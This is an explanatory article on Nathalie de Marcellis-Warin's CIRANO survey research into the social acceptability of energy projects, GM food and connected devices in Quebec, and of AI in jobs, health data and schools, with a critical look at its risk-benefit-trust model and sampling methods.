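# Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin on the social acceptability of AI and emerging technologies

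## Social acceptability in Quebec's energy disputes

Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin is a professor at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school, and heads CIRANO, a research centre shared by several Quebec universities. She is a risk-management researcher who studies why people accept or reject risky projects and technologies. Her central subject is social acceptability (*acceptabilité sociale* in French), a community's judgement of whether a project or technology is legitimate and worth its risks. She and her colleagues measured it for gas exploration, mines and vaccines before they turned to artificial intelligence.

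De Marcellis-Warin trained in management science and holds a doctorate in risk management and insurance from the École normale supérieure de Cachan in France. According to *Nathalie De Marcellis-Warin*, her profile on CIRANO's website, she joined the centre as a postdoctoral researcher in 2000, became vice-president in 2008 and has been president since 2016. Some of her work concerns practical subjects, such as the transport of dangerous goods and the safety of hospital patients. Since 2011 she has led the CIRANO Barometer, a recurring survey of about 1,000 Quebecers on the risks and issues facing their society. She regularly co-writes it with Ingrid Peignier, an engineer who directs projects at the centre, and the latest edition came out in December 2025. De Marcellis-Warin also directs the surveys of Obvia, a Quebec-based observatory on the societal impacts of AI and digital technology,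 and she contributed to the Montreal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI.

### A phrase from project politics

Shale gas is natural gas trapped in rock, which companies release by fracturing the rock with pressurised fluid. Organised opposition to plans to explore for it in the St. Lawrence lowlands began in 2010. Énergie Est was a proposed pipeline to carry crude oil from western Canada across Quebec to New Brunswick. Protests against it and other ways of moving western oil through the province began in 2013.

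Both disputes, along with many others, helped make *acceptabilité sociale* a stock phrase in Quebec. Batellier (2016), in *Acceptabilité sociale des grands projets à fort impact socio-environnemental au Québec*, lists more than a dozen major mobilisations since the early 2000s, against projects including wind farms, a gas-fired power station, a Montreal casino, industrial pig farms, mines and power lines. According to Batellier, by 2016 companies, citizens' groups and governments all based their arguments on social acceptability, usually without defining it, and the notion appeared nowhere in Quebec or Canadian law. Gendron and Friser (2015) report in *Revue de littérature critique sur l'acceptabilité sociale du développement des hydrocarbures* that the first wave of Quebec research on social acceptability dealt with wind power. The government had commissioned their review for its assessment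 of oil and gas development, and had made social acceptability one of four social themes to study.

Much of the debate over shale gas took place through the BAPE (Bureau d'audiences publiques sur l'environnement), Quebec's public hearings office for the environment. When the environment minister refers a project or question to the office, it informs the public, investigates, hears people's views and publishes a report to advise the government, which makes the decision. The office reported on shale gas in February 2011 and again in 2014, after a long technical assessment of the industry. In the second report, its commissioners described social acceptability as a collective, evolving process that would lead to a consensus among stakeholders without requiring everyone to agree. Despite the office's role in these disputes, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier reported in *Perception des risques au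 Québec* (2017) that 53% of Quebecers did not know of it in October 2016, up from 45% in 2011.

Both disputes were still open at that date. TransCanada, the company behind Énergie Est, abandoned the pipeline in October 2017. In April 2022, Quebec's National Assembly passed a law ending oil and gas exploration and production in the province, including shale gas.

### The government's definition

Quebec's energy ministry, the Ministère de l'Énergie et des Ressources naturelles, began a formal review of social acceptability in November 2014. Its consultants held 25 round tables with more than 200 participants. On 16 February 2016 the minister, Pierre Arcand, tabled a green paper (a discussion document on proposed policy) in the National Assembly. In it, the ministry described acceptability as essentially the result of a consultation process in which the promoter, elected officials, organisations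 and citizens discuss the conditions under which a project may or may not go ahead. This discussion should start before the authorisation process, while the promoter can still improve the project. The ministry also wrote that acceptability does not mean unanimity, and that a promoter needs to do more than meet legal obligations and technical standards to earn it.

The ministry acknowledged that a community may refuse a promoter's project even after consultation, but it kept the final decision for the government. The government sets the terms of authorisation "taking into account" how acceptable the community finds the project, so a refusal can influence the decision but cannot block the project by itself.

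The ministry admitted in the same document that the round tables had produced no agreed definition. Some participants said that acceptability could not be reduced to consultation, because consulting a community does not automatically win its support. Others stressed the chance to say no early, before the promoter had much money at stake. After a parliamentary committee had heard 29 people and organisations on the green paper, the Ministère de l'Énergie et des Ressources naturelles issued its final policy with a glossary that defined "promoter" and "public participation" but not "social acceptability".

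Corinne Gendron, a specialist in corporate social responsibility whom Batellier quotes at length, objects to tying social acceptability to a formal procedure. She argues that a population may come to accept a project through organised dialogue or without it. She defines acceptability as the population's assent, based on a collective judgement that the project is better than the known alternatives, including doing nothing. This definition seems more useful for measuring acceptability, because if acceptability is defined as whatever consultation produces, it becomes hard to ask whether a particular consultation worked.

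De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier quote the ministry's definition in their 2017 report, but their measure is simpler than either version. They ask individuals how strongly they favour or oppose something.

### How the Barometer works

The edition with the fullest energy figures uses an online survey that the polling firm Léger ran from 18 to 23 October 2016. The 1,008 adults who responded took 25 minutes on average. Léger selected them by quotas and strata, and the researchers weighted the answers by sex, age, mother tongue, schooling, region and the presence of children at home to match the 2011 census. Because the sample was not random, a margin of error does not strictly apply. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier give the margin for a random sample of about the same size, 3.1 percentage points, only as an indication. Earlier general surveys in 2011, 2012 and 2013 had between 1,058 and 1,130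 respondents, and the team kept most of the issues from one edition to the next to allow comparisons.

In 2016 the list had 44 issues, including earthquakes, hospital waiting times, corruption and oil exploration. Respondents answered up to four questions on each.

| What the question measures | What respondents rated | Scale | Issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | The level of risk for Quebec | Five points, negligible to very great | 44 |
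| Trust | The government's management of the issue, meaning its ability to protect people's well-being, health, safety and interests | Five points, none at all to complete | 44 |
| Perceived benefit | The size of the benefits for Quebec, such as wealth, jobs, productivity and quality of life | Five points, none at all to very beneficial | 17 |
| Social acceptability | Their own position on the project or issue | Four points, very favourable to completely opposed | 17 |

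The last two questions cover only 17 issues because it makes no sense to rate the benefits of a flood or a terrorist attack. Respondents could say that they did not know, but the acceptability scale has no neutral midpoint, so anyone with an opinion had to choose a side.

The acceptability question also began by reminding respondents that they had just rated the risks and potential benefits. This is a reasonable way to get a considered answer, but it may also have led respondents to make their position fit those ratings. The researchers' explanation of acceptability by perceived risk, perceived benefit and trust should therefore be read with some caution.

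A larger difficulty is that the Barometer samples the whole province, while the ministry's definition concerns the community directly affected by a project. An earlier survey by the same team, *L'énergie et les changements climatiques* (de Marcellis-Warin, Peignier and colleagues, 2015), suggests that this difference matters. In April 2015 the team questioned 1,010 Quebecers about energy with the Institut de l'énergie Trottier, a research institute at Polytechnique Montréal. Majorities favoured renewable energy projects and opposed most non-renewable ones. Support for every kind of project fell significantly when respondents imagined it in their own neighbourhood, although the order of preference stayed the same. In the 2016 Barometer, 63% of Quebecers favoured building wind farms, yet wind projects are among the longest-running disputes on Batellier's list. A province-wide percentage is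 best read as a measure of general opinion, and it can be a poor guide to how the people next to the site will receive a project.

### Gas and oil, 2011 to 2016

The October 2016 survey took place while a parliamentary committee was studying Bill 106, a law to carry out Quebec's energy policy, which the government presented as a way to regulate any oil and gas exploration strictly. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier found that 64% of Quebecers opposed exploration for shale gas, while 26% favoured it and 11% did not know. For oil exploration, 51% were opposed and 43% were in favour. More respondents opposed operating a nuclear power station than either kind of exploration, at three-quarters.

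The share of people completely opposed to shale gas exploration fell from 46% in 2011 to 42% in 2013 and 38% in 2016, while the share completely opposed to oil exploration rose from 18% to 21% and then 23%. Sampling noise could account for much of the change between any two consecutive surveys, but the full five-year shifts are larger than noise would usually produce in surveys of this size.

The trend is less consistent in the average scores, which use a four-point scale where 4 means completely opposed. Shale gas fell from 3.26 in 2011 to 3.05 in 2013, then barely moved, reaching 3.08 in 2016. Oil dipped from 2.54 in 2011 to 2.45 in 2013, even though the number of most determined opponents was already growing, then rose to 2.68 in 2016.

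De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier suspect that media coverage explains the change. They cite Google searches in Quebec, where people looked up "gaz de schiste" almost as often as "pétrole" in 2011 and 2012, but afterwards searches for "pétrole" were far more common. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is thin. People search for oil for many reasons, including the price of petrol, and the researchers did not test whether those who followed the news more closely had changed their minds more.

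The Barometer had no question on the acceptability of Énergie Est. The nearest evidence comes from respondents' ranking of pipeline, road, rail and ship by the risk of moving dangerous goods. In October 2016, 34% ranked pipelines as the riskiest, up from 18% in November 2013. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier connect the rise to publicity about pipeline projects, above all Énergie Est. But the 2013 survey took place four months after a runaway oil train derailed and exploded in the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic, killing 47 people. By 2016, the share ranking rail as the riskiest had fallen from 32% to 19%, so part of the increase for pipelines may reflect fading memories of the disaster. Opinion on pipelines was also sharply divided, with 35% ranking them as the least risky. In 2016, 58% of respondents ranked rail among the two riskiest, compared with 55% for road and 49% for pipelines.

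The wording of the question also mattered. When de Marcellis-Warin and colleagues asked in 2015 where Quebec should get its oil, the most popular answer was Quebec itself, at 42%, compared with 19% for western Canada. Eighteen months later, a majority opposed exploring for oil at all. These results can be consistent, since a person may oppose drilling but still prefer local oil to imported oil if the province must burn some. But promoters and opponents of drilling could each cite the result that suited them, with some justification.

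The comparison between gas and oil also suggests that fear is not the main reason for opposition. In 2016, almost equal shares of Quebecers saw a great or very great risk in exploration for shale gas (41%) and oil (39%), yet opposition to shale gas was 13 points higher. Views of the two differed more on benefits and trust. Half of Quebecers saw little or no benefit in shale gas, against 38% for oil, and 62% had little or no trust in the government to manage it, against 55% for oil.

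## How perceived risk, perceived benefit and trust produce acceptance

In the 2017 Barometer, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier offer a general explanation for results like those on gas and oil. They start from a rule of thumb in the psychology of risk, that people accept a risk when they think its benefits outweigh it. They then add trust in the government, which is sensible because few people can check for themselves whether a mine or a pipeline is safe, and most have to rely on whoever supervises it.

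### Two layers of influence

In the model, three judgements determine how acceptable a person finds a project: how risky it seems, how beneficial it seems, and how far the person trusts the government to manage it. Personal characteristics such as sex, age and income shape these judgements, as do the amount and complexity of the available information and whether people know where to find it. For example, a resident who cannot find readable information about a proposed mine may overestimate its dangers or overlook its benefits, and so oppose it.

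The evidence for the second layer is weaker. In the October 2016 survey, 68% of Quebecers did not know where to find information about risky projects, and 304 respondents (30%) could not rate the risk of at least two issues. Of these 304, 45% blamed a lack of information and 37% its complexity, but 35% said the subject did not interest or concern them. These answers help explain why some people have no view of a risk, but they do not show that better-informed people judge projects differently. The evidence on personal characteristics is more direct. For instance, men favoured mining more than women did, and support for it rose with household income.

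De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier also include "erroneous evaluation" of risks and benefits in their diagram of the model. Their clearest example is flooding, which only 12% of Quebecers considered a great or very great risk, although it is the province's main natural hazard. That opinion can be checked against the record of past floods. It is harder to call the public's view of genetically modified (GM) food a mistake, because people may disagree with experts about what counts as harm as well as how likely that harm is.

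### The test on 17 issues

The researchers tested the first layer in two ways, using the 17 issues for which respondents had rated both risks and benefits. They first compared the average scores for each issue. Vaccination, internet-connected devices and wind farms had the highest perceived benefits and were the three most accepted. Nuclear power, GM food and industrial chemicals had the lowest perceived benefits and met the most opposition. All but one of the issues that Quebecers opposed on average combined high perceived risk with low trust.

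Nuclear power was the exception. Respondents gave it an average risk of 2.47 out of 5, the lowest of the ten industrial issues and slightly below wind farms, yet they opposed it more than anything else on the list. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier note the anomaly but don't explain it. Quebec had closed its only working nuclear station, Gentilly-2, at the end of 2012, so respondents may have seen little risk but still opposed running a station. Perceived benefit predicted the opposition to nuclear power, but perceived risk did not.

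The second test compared individuals. For each of the 17 issues, the researchers checked whether respondents who saw more risk were more opposed, and whether those who saw more benefit or had more trust were more favourable. All three relationships held for every issue. This consistency across subjects as different as vaccination and landfill sites is good evidence that the three judgements are related to acceptability. It is less informative about how strong the relationships are, because in a sample of about 1,000 people, a correlation as weak as 0.06 is statistically significant by the usual test, and the researchers give the size of the correlations only for GM food.

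### Genetically modified food

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship. For eating food that contains GM ingredients, acceptability had a correlation of −0.462 with perceived risk, 0.545 with perceived benefit and 0.314 with trust in the government. (These signs treat a higher score as more favourable, whereas the Barometer's published averages run the other way.)

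Squaring a coefficient gives the share of the variation in one answer that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for, which is about 21% for risk, 30% for benefit and 10% for trust. These shares can't be added to conclude that the model explains 61% of the differences in opinion, because the three judgements overlap. On all 44 issues in the survey, people who saw more risk also had less trust in the government, so part of the variation linked to risk is also linked to trust and would be counted twice.

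The formula for two factors shows how much this can matter:

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) ÷ (1 − r₁₂²)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of acceptability with risk and with benefit, r₁₂ is the correlation between risk and benefit, and R² is the share of the variation in acceptability that risk and benefit explain together. De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier do not give r₁₂. If it were −0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, R² would be about 34%, compared with 51% if the separate shares were simply added. The true figure for all three judgements must be at least 30%, the share for benefit alone, but the published numbers are not enough to calculate it more exactly.

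The correlations also do not show what causes what. People may oppose GM food because it seems risky and useless, as the model assumes, or they may rate it as risky and useless because they already dislike the idea. A general suspicion of large food companies could also produce all of these answers. The reminder in the acceptability question may also have strengthened the correlations.

### Rules and the right to know

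De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier suggest that acceptability also depends on whether people think the rules are strict enough. Among respondents who considered rail transport of dangerous goods under-regulated, 18% favoured moving such goods at all, compared with 31% of those who considered the rules sufficient. The researchers found significant differences of the same kind for road, ship and pipeline, and concluded that the government should tell people more about the rules it had introduced since the Lac-Mégantic disaster.

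Changes over time give this advice less support. The share of Quebecers who considered rail under-regulated fell from 75% in November 2013 to 57% in October 2016. If that belief were a main cause of opposition to moving dangerous goods, that opposition should have fallen too. Instead, the average position moved slightly towards opposition between the 2013 and 2016 Barometers, from 2.95 to 3.02 out of 4. This comparison is rough, because the 2013 figures come from two different surveys and publicity about pipelines may have increased opposition. Some of those who said they were opposed may also have wanted only tighter control, since few people expect to live without fuel or medicines.

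The other influence is the right to know. The researchers argue that Quebecers object less to eating GM food than to eating it without knowing. They base this on 313 comments about labelling on a website linked to a government food summit, and on a 2015 Ipsos poll in which 88% of Canadians wanted labels on GM food. This evidence is weak. People who comment on such a website are rarely typical of the public, and a network that campaigns on biotechnology commissioned the poll. People may also want labels so they can avoid GM food. In the Barometer itself, 73% opposed eating GM food, but the survey didn't include a question about whether they would accept it with a label. The researchers' argument may be right, but supporting it would require an answer to that question.

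### New technologies before AI

The 2016 survey did not cover AI, but it covered four other technologies in enough detail to compare them. The table gives their average ratings out of 5 for risk, benefit and trust. Nanotechnology means engineering materials at the scale of billionths of a metre, and genomics in health means using genetic information in medical care.

| Technology | Perceived risk | Perceived benefit | Trust in government | In favour | Opposed | No position |
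|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected devices | 2.94 | 3.47 | 3.06 | 73% | 20% | 7% |
| Genomics in health | 2.86 | 2.96 | 2.69 | 50% | 33% | 16% |
| Nanotechnology | 2.61 | 3.18 | 2.72 | 49% | 23% | 28% |
| Eating GM food | 3.15 | 2.00 | 2.37 | 20% | 73% | 7% |

Quebecers saw connected devices as riskier than nanotechnology or genomics, yet connected devices were by far the most popular. Respondents considered them only slightly less risky than GM food but much more beneficial, and had more trust in the government to manage them. As with gas and oil, perceived risk alone would have predicted acceptance poorly.

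However, the 73% in favour of connected devices were judging a category that included smartphones, and 84% of respondents already owned at least one connected device. Far fewer had one for home security (13%) or for controlling the heating and other household functions (11%). De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier suggest that, given the level of support, the government could make more use of connected devices in its policies and major projects, and they give pollution sensors on lamp posts as an example of collective use. But people who like a phone they chose to buy may feel differently about a sensor the city installs on their street.

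Respondents who took a position on nanotechnology were favourable on average, but 28% took none, the same share that could not rate its risk. Those in favour therefore fell just short of a majority of all respondents. Because so many people cannot judge the technology, opinion may change quickly in either direction once they hear more about it.

### Trust becomes the keystone

Eight years later, de Marcellis-Warin and Christophe Mondin, a research professional at CIRANO, adapted the model for a survey of Quebec parents about AI in schools, which the education ministry had commissioned (*Intelligence artificielle en milieu scolaire*, 2025). This version has four main factors: perceived benefits, perceived risks, trust in the parties involved, and sources of information, which had previously been a background factor. Trust covers teachers and schools as well as the government.

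The role of trust also changes. In 2017 it was one of three parallel judgements, but in the later version it affects how parents weigh benefits against risks. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin call trust the keystone (*clé de voûte*) of social acceptability. They argue that without it, parents may find even the strictest safeguards inadequate and see transparency as a trick.

This is hard to reconcile with the GM food results, in which trust was the weakest of the three correlates. An indirect effect, in which trust makes a technology seem less risky, cannot explain the low correlation of 0.314, because a simple correlation would already include it. A better explanation is that the 2017 survey asked only about trust in the government, while opinions on GM food may depend more on trust in farmers, food companies or scientists. Mining, though only one issue, provides some evidence that trust matters.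 It became less acceptable between 2013 and 2016, which perceived risk and benefit cannot explain, since its perceived risk stayed the same and its perceived benefits rose. Trust in the government's management of mining fell, which de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier suggest as a possible explanation.

The one strong association in the school study is between refusal and a complete lack of trust. Of the 258 parents who trusted nobody with school data, 93% also said no to both AI tools each time they were asked. Both groups answered "no" to every question in a series, so some of the overlap may come from parents who rejected everything without much thought. The published summary does not compare the weight of the four factors. The keystone claim requires evidence that the same safeguard reassures trusting parents more than distrustful ones, and the summary does not report that comparison either.

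The evidence for treating information sources as a main factor is also mixed. In 2016, people who relied heavily on free newspapers saw more risk in most of the 44 issues. Heavy internet use made little difference that year, although it had made a difference in 2011.

An experiment could test the effect of trust more conclusively than further correlations. *Multi-stakeholder Perspective on Responsible Artificial Intelligence and Acceptability in Education* (Karran, Charland and colleagues, 2024) used vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary situations, with students, teachers and parents. The four scenarios varied features of the AI such as its transparency and privacy protection. Researchers could study trust in the same way by describing an identical tool to every parent, but telling some at random that the school would run it and others that the ministry would. Any difference in acceptance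 would then come from who ran the tool.

### An opinion or a political process?

Marie-José Fortin and Yann Fournis, of the Université du Québec à Rimouski, object to explaining acceptability through individual perceptions. In *Vers une définition ascendante de l'acceptabilité sociale* (2014), they define acceptability as a political process in which many actors evaluate a project together and gradually build arrangements and rules. The actors regard these as legitimate because they fit the actors' vision of the territory and how it should develop.

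They analyse the process at three levels. At the first, people and groups work out what a project means for them, and at the second, they negotiate compromises and rules. The third covers slower changes in a region's economy and politics, such as changes in who profits from its natural resources. In *Facteurs pour une analyse intégrée de l'acceptabilité sociale*, a related study of shale gas, Fortin and Fournis (2013) propose that a project is socially acceptable when the three levels more or less converge.

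Fortin and Fournis's main example is wind power in eastern Quebec. In the 1990s the Gaspésie region was in economic crisis, with unemployment reaching 23.5% in 1997, and its leaders chose wind as a way to recover. The first large wind farms met little resistance. From 2005, as more projects advanced, residents of the neighbouring Bas-Saint-Laurent region began to protest about the landscape, their exclusion from planning, and large private firms exploiting a local resource. Municipalities responded with rules to keep turbines away from homes, and local governments in Gaspésie became financial partners in new projects. Almost none of this would show up in a poll finding that most Quebecers like wind power. Fortin and Fournis add that setting national polls against local opposition can do harm, because it makes opponents look like deviants to be managed instead of people with reasons of their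 own.

In the shale gas study, several people whom the team interviewed in one area were open to the industry at first, but came to reject it as they learned more and argued about it. The Barometer surveys a new sample each time, so it cannot track such changes in individuals. Fortin and Fournis also analysed the 200 briefs submitted to the 2010 public hearings. Political decision-making and regulation came up in 92% of them, and the environment in 70%. Many participants wanted a different way of making decisions, which lower risks or higher benefits would not have given them.

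Gendron, Joly and colleagues also treat acceptability as a collective process in *L'acceptabilité sociale des projets politiques, technologiques et d'infrastructures*, a March 2026 report for France's Académie des technologies. In one case, they compare trout and oysters that scientists have altered to carry three sets of chromosomes, which makes them grow faster. The modification was much the same in both, but it affected the two trades very differently. The altered trout now make up more than 60% of the trout available in France and have caused no major controversy. The altered oysters led to a court case and a dispute over labelling, because they come from hatcheries and so threaten growers who collect young oysters from the sea.

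Surveys still have considerable advantages. Only a third of the shale gas briefs came from individual citizens, and a survey reaches many people who would never write one. Researchers also use surveys to ask the same questions about many issues over several years, and the results can contradict their expectations, as they did for nuclear power. The process view is harder to test because Fortin and Fournis give no measure of how far the three levels must converge. The two approaches are partly compatible, since individual perceptions belong to the first of Fortin and Fournis's levels, and Gendron and colleagues accept that the individual level is relevant.

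A survey's usefulness depends largely on where the affected people live. The 2016 Barometer found 81% support for mining in the Côte-Nord, a mining region, compared with 58% in Quebec as a whole, but only about 17 of its respondents lived in the Côte-Nord, too few to represent the region. The parents affected by AI in schools, by contrast, live all over Quebec, so a survey of parents can come much closer to representing the affected community, provided that those who answer resemble those who do not.

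## What the surveys found about trust and fairness in AI

De Marcellis-Warin began asking Quebecers about AI in 2018. She and her colleagues asked about jobs that year, health data in 2022 and schools in late 2024, when they surveyed parents. Because the questions changed each time, the results can't be read as a trend.

### Jobs and worry in 2018

De Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2018) report in *Baromètre CIRANO 2018 étude de cas sur l'intelligence artificielle* on 1,013 Quebecers surveyed about AI for the April 2018 Barometer. Of these, 35% were worried about the development of AI and robots, whether asked about themselves or Quebec as a whole. Worry was more common among people with a secondary school diploma and in households earning less than $40,000. Forty-five percent of respondents said the subject interested them.

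Fifty-three percent of respondents expected many Quebec workers to lose their jobs to AI, but only 17% expected to lose their own. These answers are compatible, since many people would be out of work if 17% of workers lost their jobs. Skilled tradespeople and manual workers were more likely to expect to lose their jobs (27%) than university graduates were (11%). Similarly, 61% of respondents expected AI to change many workers' tasks, while 26% expected it to change their own.

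When the researchers asked what governments should do first, 54% of respondents chose support for employees who might be laid off because of new technology. This share did not vary with income, region, occupation, schooling or language, so many people who felt safe themselves wanted help for those who were not. That is a view about fairness, although the survey did not use the word. Protecting the personal data that connected devices and AI programs collect came next, at 47%.

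The definition of AI makes the answers hard to interpret. The researchers told respondents that AI meant a computer program or robot able to think for itself beyond its initial programming. Their examples included self-driving cars and robots that help doctors make decisions, but also smart watches and heating controlled by phone. Phone-controlled heating doesn't fit the definition, because it only follows its programming. The 35% of respondents who were worried probably included people who had very different technologies in mind.

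### Health data in 2022

In November 2022, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin presented a survey of 1,005 Quebecers on sharing health data and using AI in health. CIRANO (2022) published the highlights, which Montréal InVivo's *Développement responsable de l'innovation IA et santé* (2023) describes as intermediate results. ChatGPT came out less than two weeks after the presentation, so the respondents were not thinking of chatbots.

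Trust depended heavily on who would manage the data. Three-quarters of respondents trusted health professionals and 59% trusted university researchers, but only 18% trusted the large technology companies, which the survey called GAFAM (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft). A hospital that buys its software from one of these companies involves both the most and the least trusted groups, and the published results do not show which would influence patients more.

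Nine in ten respondents saw very strong benefits for health services, but 53% thought it "possible" or "certain" that health data would leak into the public domain, mainly through a security breach. That figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because a person can call a leak possible and still think it unlikely.

CIRANO also points to a mismatch between what people said about their data and what they did. While 53% said they never or very rarely shared personal data, 83% had a profile on a social network, so at least 36% were in both groups. These answers conflict less if respondents took "personal data" to mean bank details or medical records and not a name and a photograph. The survey also found that people seemed to care more about a health app's ease of use than about its effectiveness, security or privacy. If so, the concerns people express about data may not reliably predict which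 apps they install.

### How the school study measured benefits and risks

For the school study, the most detailed of the three, De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin wrote an online questionnaire with help from the education ministry and three federations of parents' committees. Between October and December 2024, 3,264 parents completed it. Of these, 82.9% said they knew what AI was, but 21.7% had no idea what generative AI (tools such as ChatGPT that produce text or images) was.

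Parents first rated the importance of six possible benefits on a five-point scale. They rated identifying struggling pupils early and supporting pupils with disabilities or learning difficulties highest. Live homework help, the use closest to what a chatbot already offers, drew more moderate support. The researchers combined the six ratings into a score and divided the scale into equal thirds. By this score, 65.3% of parents saw a strong benefit, 27% a medium one and 7.7% a weak one.

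For risks, parents considered seven possible problems and rated each for likelihood and for gravity. Five concerned their own child:

- a leak of the child's school data
- errors in the recorded data
- a faulty analysis that misinforms the parents
- a prediction that the child will pass the year when he or she is in difficulty
- guidance on future studies that ignores the child's wishes

The other two risks were that teachers would have less contact with pupils and less room for professional judgement. A quarter of parents considered each of these certain to happen. On the combined score, 32.8% of parents saw a high risk, 61.2% a medium risk and 5.9% a low risk.

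Parents rated how likely each risk was, but they rated only how important each benefit was. The scores therefore don't show that twice as many parents see a strong benefit as see a high risk. A mother who considers it very important to spot struggling pupils early would count towards a strong benefit even if she doubts that software can do it.

The risk score also depends on how the researchers combined the ratings for likelihood and gravity, and the published summary does not give the formula. If they added the two ratings, a parent who answered four out of five for both on every risk would score 8 on a scale from 2 to 10, which is in the top third. If they multiplied them, as risk analysts often do, the same parent would score 16 on a scale from 1 to 25, where the top third starts at 17, and would count as seeing only a medium risk.

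For each of the seven problems, 65% to 75% of parents answered "possible" or "certain", the top two points of the scale, and 65% to 85% called the problem very or extremely serious. Yet only a third ended up in the high-risk group, which multiplication would help explain. The "medium" group may therefore include many parents who are quite worried.

Since 65.3% of parents saw a strong benefit and 94% saw at least a medium risk, at least 59% must have seen both. So most of these parents thought the tools could do a lot of good and some harm, whatever the formula, provided the categories mean roughly what their names suggest.

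### Whom parents trust

Parents said yes or no when asked if they trusted teachers, schools and government institutions to keep school data secure, be transparent about how the data are used, and develop fair technologies and services. The table gives the share who said yes.

| | Security | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 77.6% | 78.0% | Not asked |
| Schools | 74.4% | 69.2% | 67.3% |
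| Government institutions | 65.9% | 53.0% | 53.0% |

Parents trust schools more on security than on transparency, by 5 points, and government by 13. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin write that the same is true of teachers, but the teachers' figure is slightly higher for transparency, a difference of only about 13 parents.

Teachers, the exception, are also the people parents turn to most for information about education (73%). Parents can question a teacher directly, whereas few ever speak to anyone at the ministry. That might explain why parents have less trust in the transparency of more remote institutions, but the researchers did not ask them for their reasons.

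Despite teachers' high scores, parents may not trust an AI tool just because a teacher uses it. Teachers rarely decide where a tool stores its data or what its supplier does with the data. The study did not ask about suppliers, though technology companies had been among the least trusted groups in the health-data survey. A parent who trusts the school but not the software company could therefore answer yes to every question and still object to the tool.

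Men, parents with only primary or secondary schooling and parents living outside the Montreal area were over-represented among the roughly 8% of parents who trusted nobody. Men and parents with less schooling were also more likely to see a low risk. These results do not fit easily with a simple version of the researchers' model, in which low trust makes a technology seem more dangerous, although they may concern different people within the same broad groups. The summary does not report how trust and the risk score relate among individual parents, which would show whether the results conflict with the model.

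### Where fairness comes in

Fairness appears in the study only as part of trust, as something parents may or may not expect schools and government to deliver, and is not one of the four factors in the researchers' model. The results show how many parents have that expectation, but they can't show whether a fair tool is more acceptable than an unfair one.

The question was only about developing fair technologies and services, which may be why the researchers left out teachers, who seldom develop either. Schools and ministries also buy much of their software. A parent who answered no may have doubted the ministry's intentions or its ability to build software.

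Two of the seven risks involve mistaken analyses of a parent's own child, but none is that a tool might work worse for some groups of pupils than for others, such as those who speak another language at home. Fairness between pupils does come up among the benefits, in the support for children with disabilities or difficulties, and parents gave that use great importance. They seem to care about fairness, at least when it means extra help for those who need it. The study did not cover whether they would reject a useful tool because it served other people's children badly.

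### Who answered the school study

The three federations that had helped design the questionnaire and a group representing private-school parents sent it to parents through their networks. To get more replies, the ministry mentioned the survey in December in a message to the heads of school service centres and boards, and in an internal message. Parents chose whether to take part.

This is a much weaker basis for estimating public opinion than the Barometer's quotas and weighting. A random sample of 3,264 would have a margin of error of about 1.7 percentage points, but these respondents chose to reply, and a large sample doesn't correct for that. The associations probably reach parents who take a close interest in their children's schools. Some people who saw the ministry's messages may work in the education system, and so may have been rating their own employer. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin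 fairly call the study exploratory, but they also describe its results as those of "Quebec parents".

There is some evidence that the respondents were unusually keen on the technology. In late 2024, 30.6% of them used generative AI regularly. Regular use appears lower in NETendances, a survey of Quebecers' digital habits by a separate team at Université Laval. The Académie de la transformation numérique's *Intelligence artificielle générative* (2025) reports that 33% of Quebec internet users had tried generative AI in 2024 and that 38% of those used it at least weekly, or about 13% of all internet users.

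Parents of schoolchildren are younger than the average internet user, so some difference is to be expected. But even if every weekly user in 2024 had been under 55, only about 21% of that age group would have used the tools weekly, since the 2025 figures imply that people under 55 make up about 59% of internet users. "Regularly" and "weekly" are not quite the same, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the parents who replied were more familiar with AI than most people their age.

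This probably made the results more favourable. In the 2025 NETendances survey, users of generative AI were on average 18 points more likely than non-users to find a given use of it acceptable. But firm opponents also have a reason to answer a survey about AI in schools, so some of the bias may be in the other direction. Comparisons between groups that the same parents rated are more reliable than the percentages themselves. The recruitment could easily have shifted trust in teachers by several points, but it is unlikely to explain the whole 25-point gap between teachers and government on transparency.

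### Surveys since the school study

In the latest Barometer, *Baromètre CIRANO 2025*, de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier (2025) asked 1,004 Quebecers in August 2025 about 57 issues, but AI was not one of them. Their introduction mentions AI as a force behind disinformation. AI's absence from the list is surprising, since the list includes cryptocurrencies and nanotechnology, and it means there is still no Barometer score for AI to compare with those for mines or vaccines.

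The survey issues closest to trust and fairness in AI concern data and connected devices. In 2025, 56% of respondents saw a great or very great risk in the confidentiality of data online or on connected devices, and 48% had little or no trust in the government to manage it. Support for using connected devices fell from 73% in 2016 to 65% in 2025. Over the same period, average perceived risk (2.94 to 2.87 out of 5) and trust (3.06 to 3.01) hardly changed, but perceived benefit fell from 3.47 to 3.20. As with gas, oil and GM food, acceptance followed perceived benefit more closely than perceived risk.

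De Marcellis-Warin also has a project on the acceptability of AI and the users of activity trackers, the wristbands and watches that record exercise and heart rate. CIRANO lists four co-researchers on the project, including Peignier and Mondin, but no publication. Results would be useful because people buy trackers even though the devices give health data to the technology companies that Quebecers said they distrusted.

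NETendances is the better source for recent opinion on AI itself. The team questioned 993 internet users in October 2025, and Université Laval announced the results in *Plus de la moitié des internautes du Québec utilisent un outil d'intelligence* (March 2026). The share who had used generative AI rose from 33% to 52% in one year. Use grew even though 90% of those who knew of the technology had at least one fear about it. Users named five fears on average, compared with six for non-users.

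Between 2024 and 2025, users' trust in generative AI for advice on everyday decisions rose from 5.3 to 6.1 out of 10, while non-users' trust fell from 4.3 to 3.9. Part of this apparent polarisation may come from people changing groups. If the non-users with the most trust started using the tools, the average among the remaining non-users would fall even if nobody lost trust. Weighted by group size, average trust was roughly 4.7 in 2024 and 5.1 in 2025, so trust seems to have risen slightly overall.

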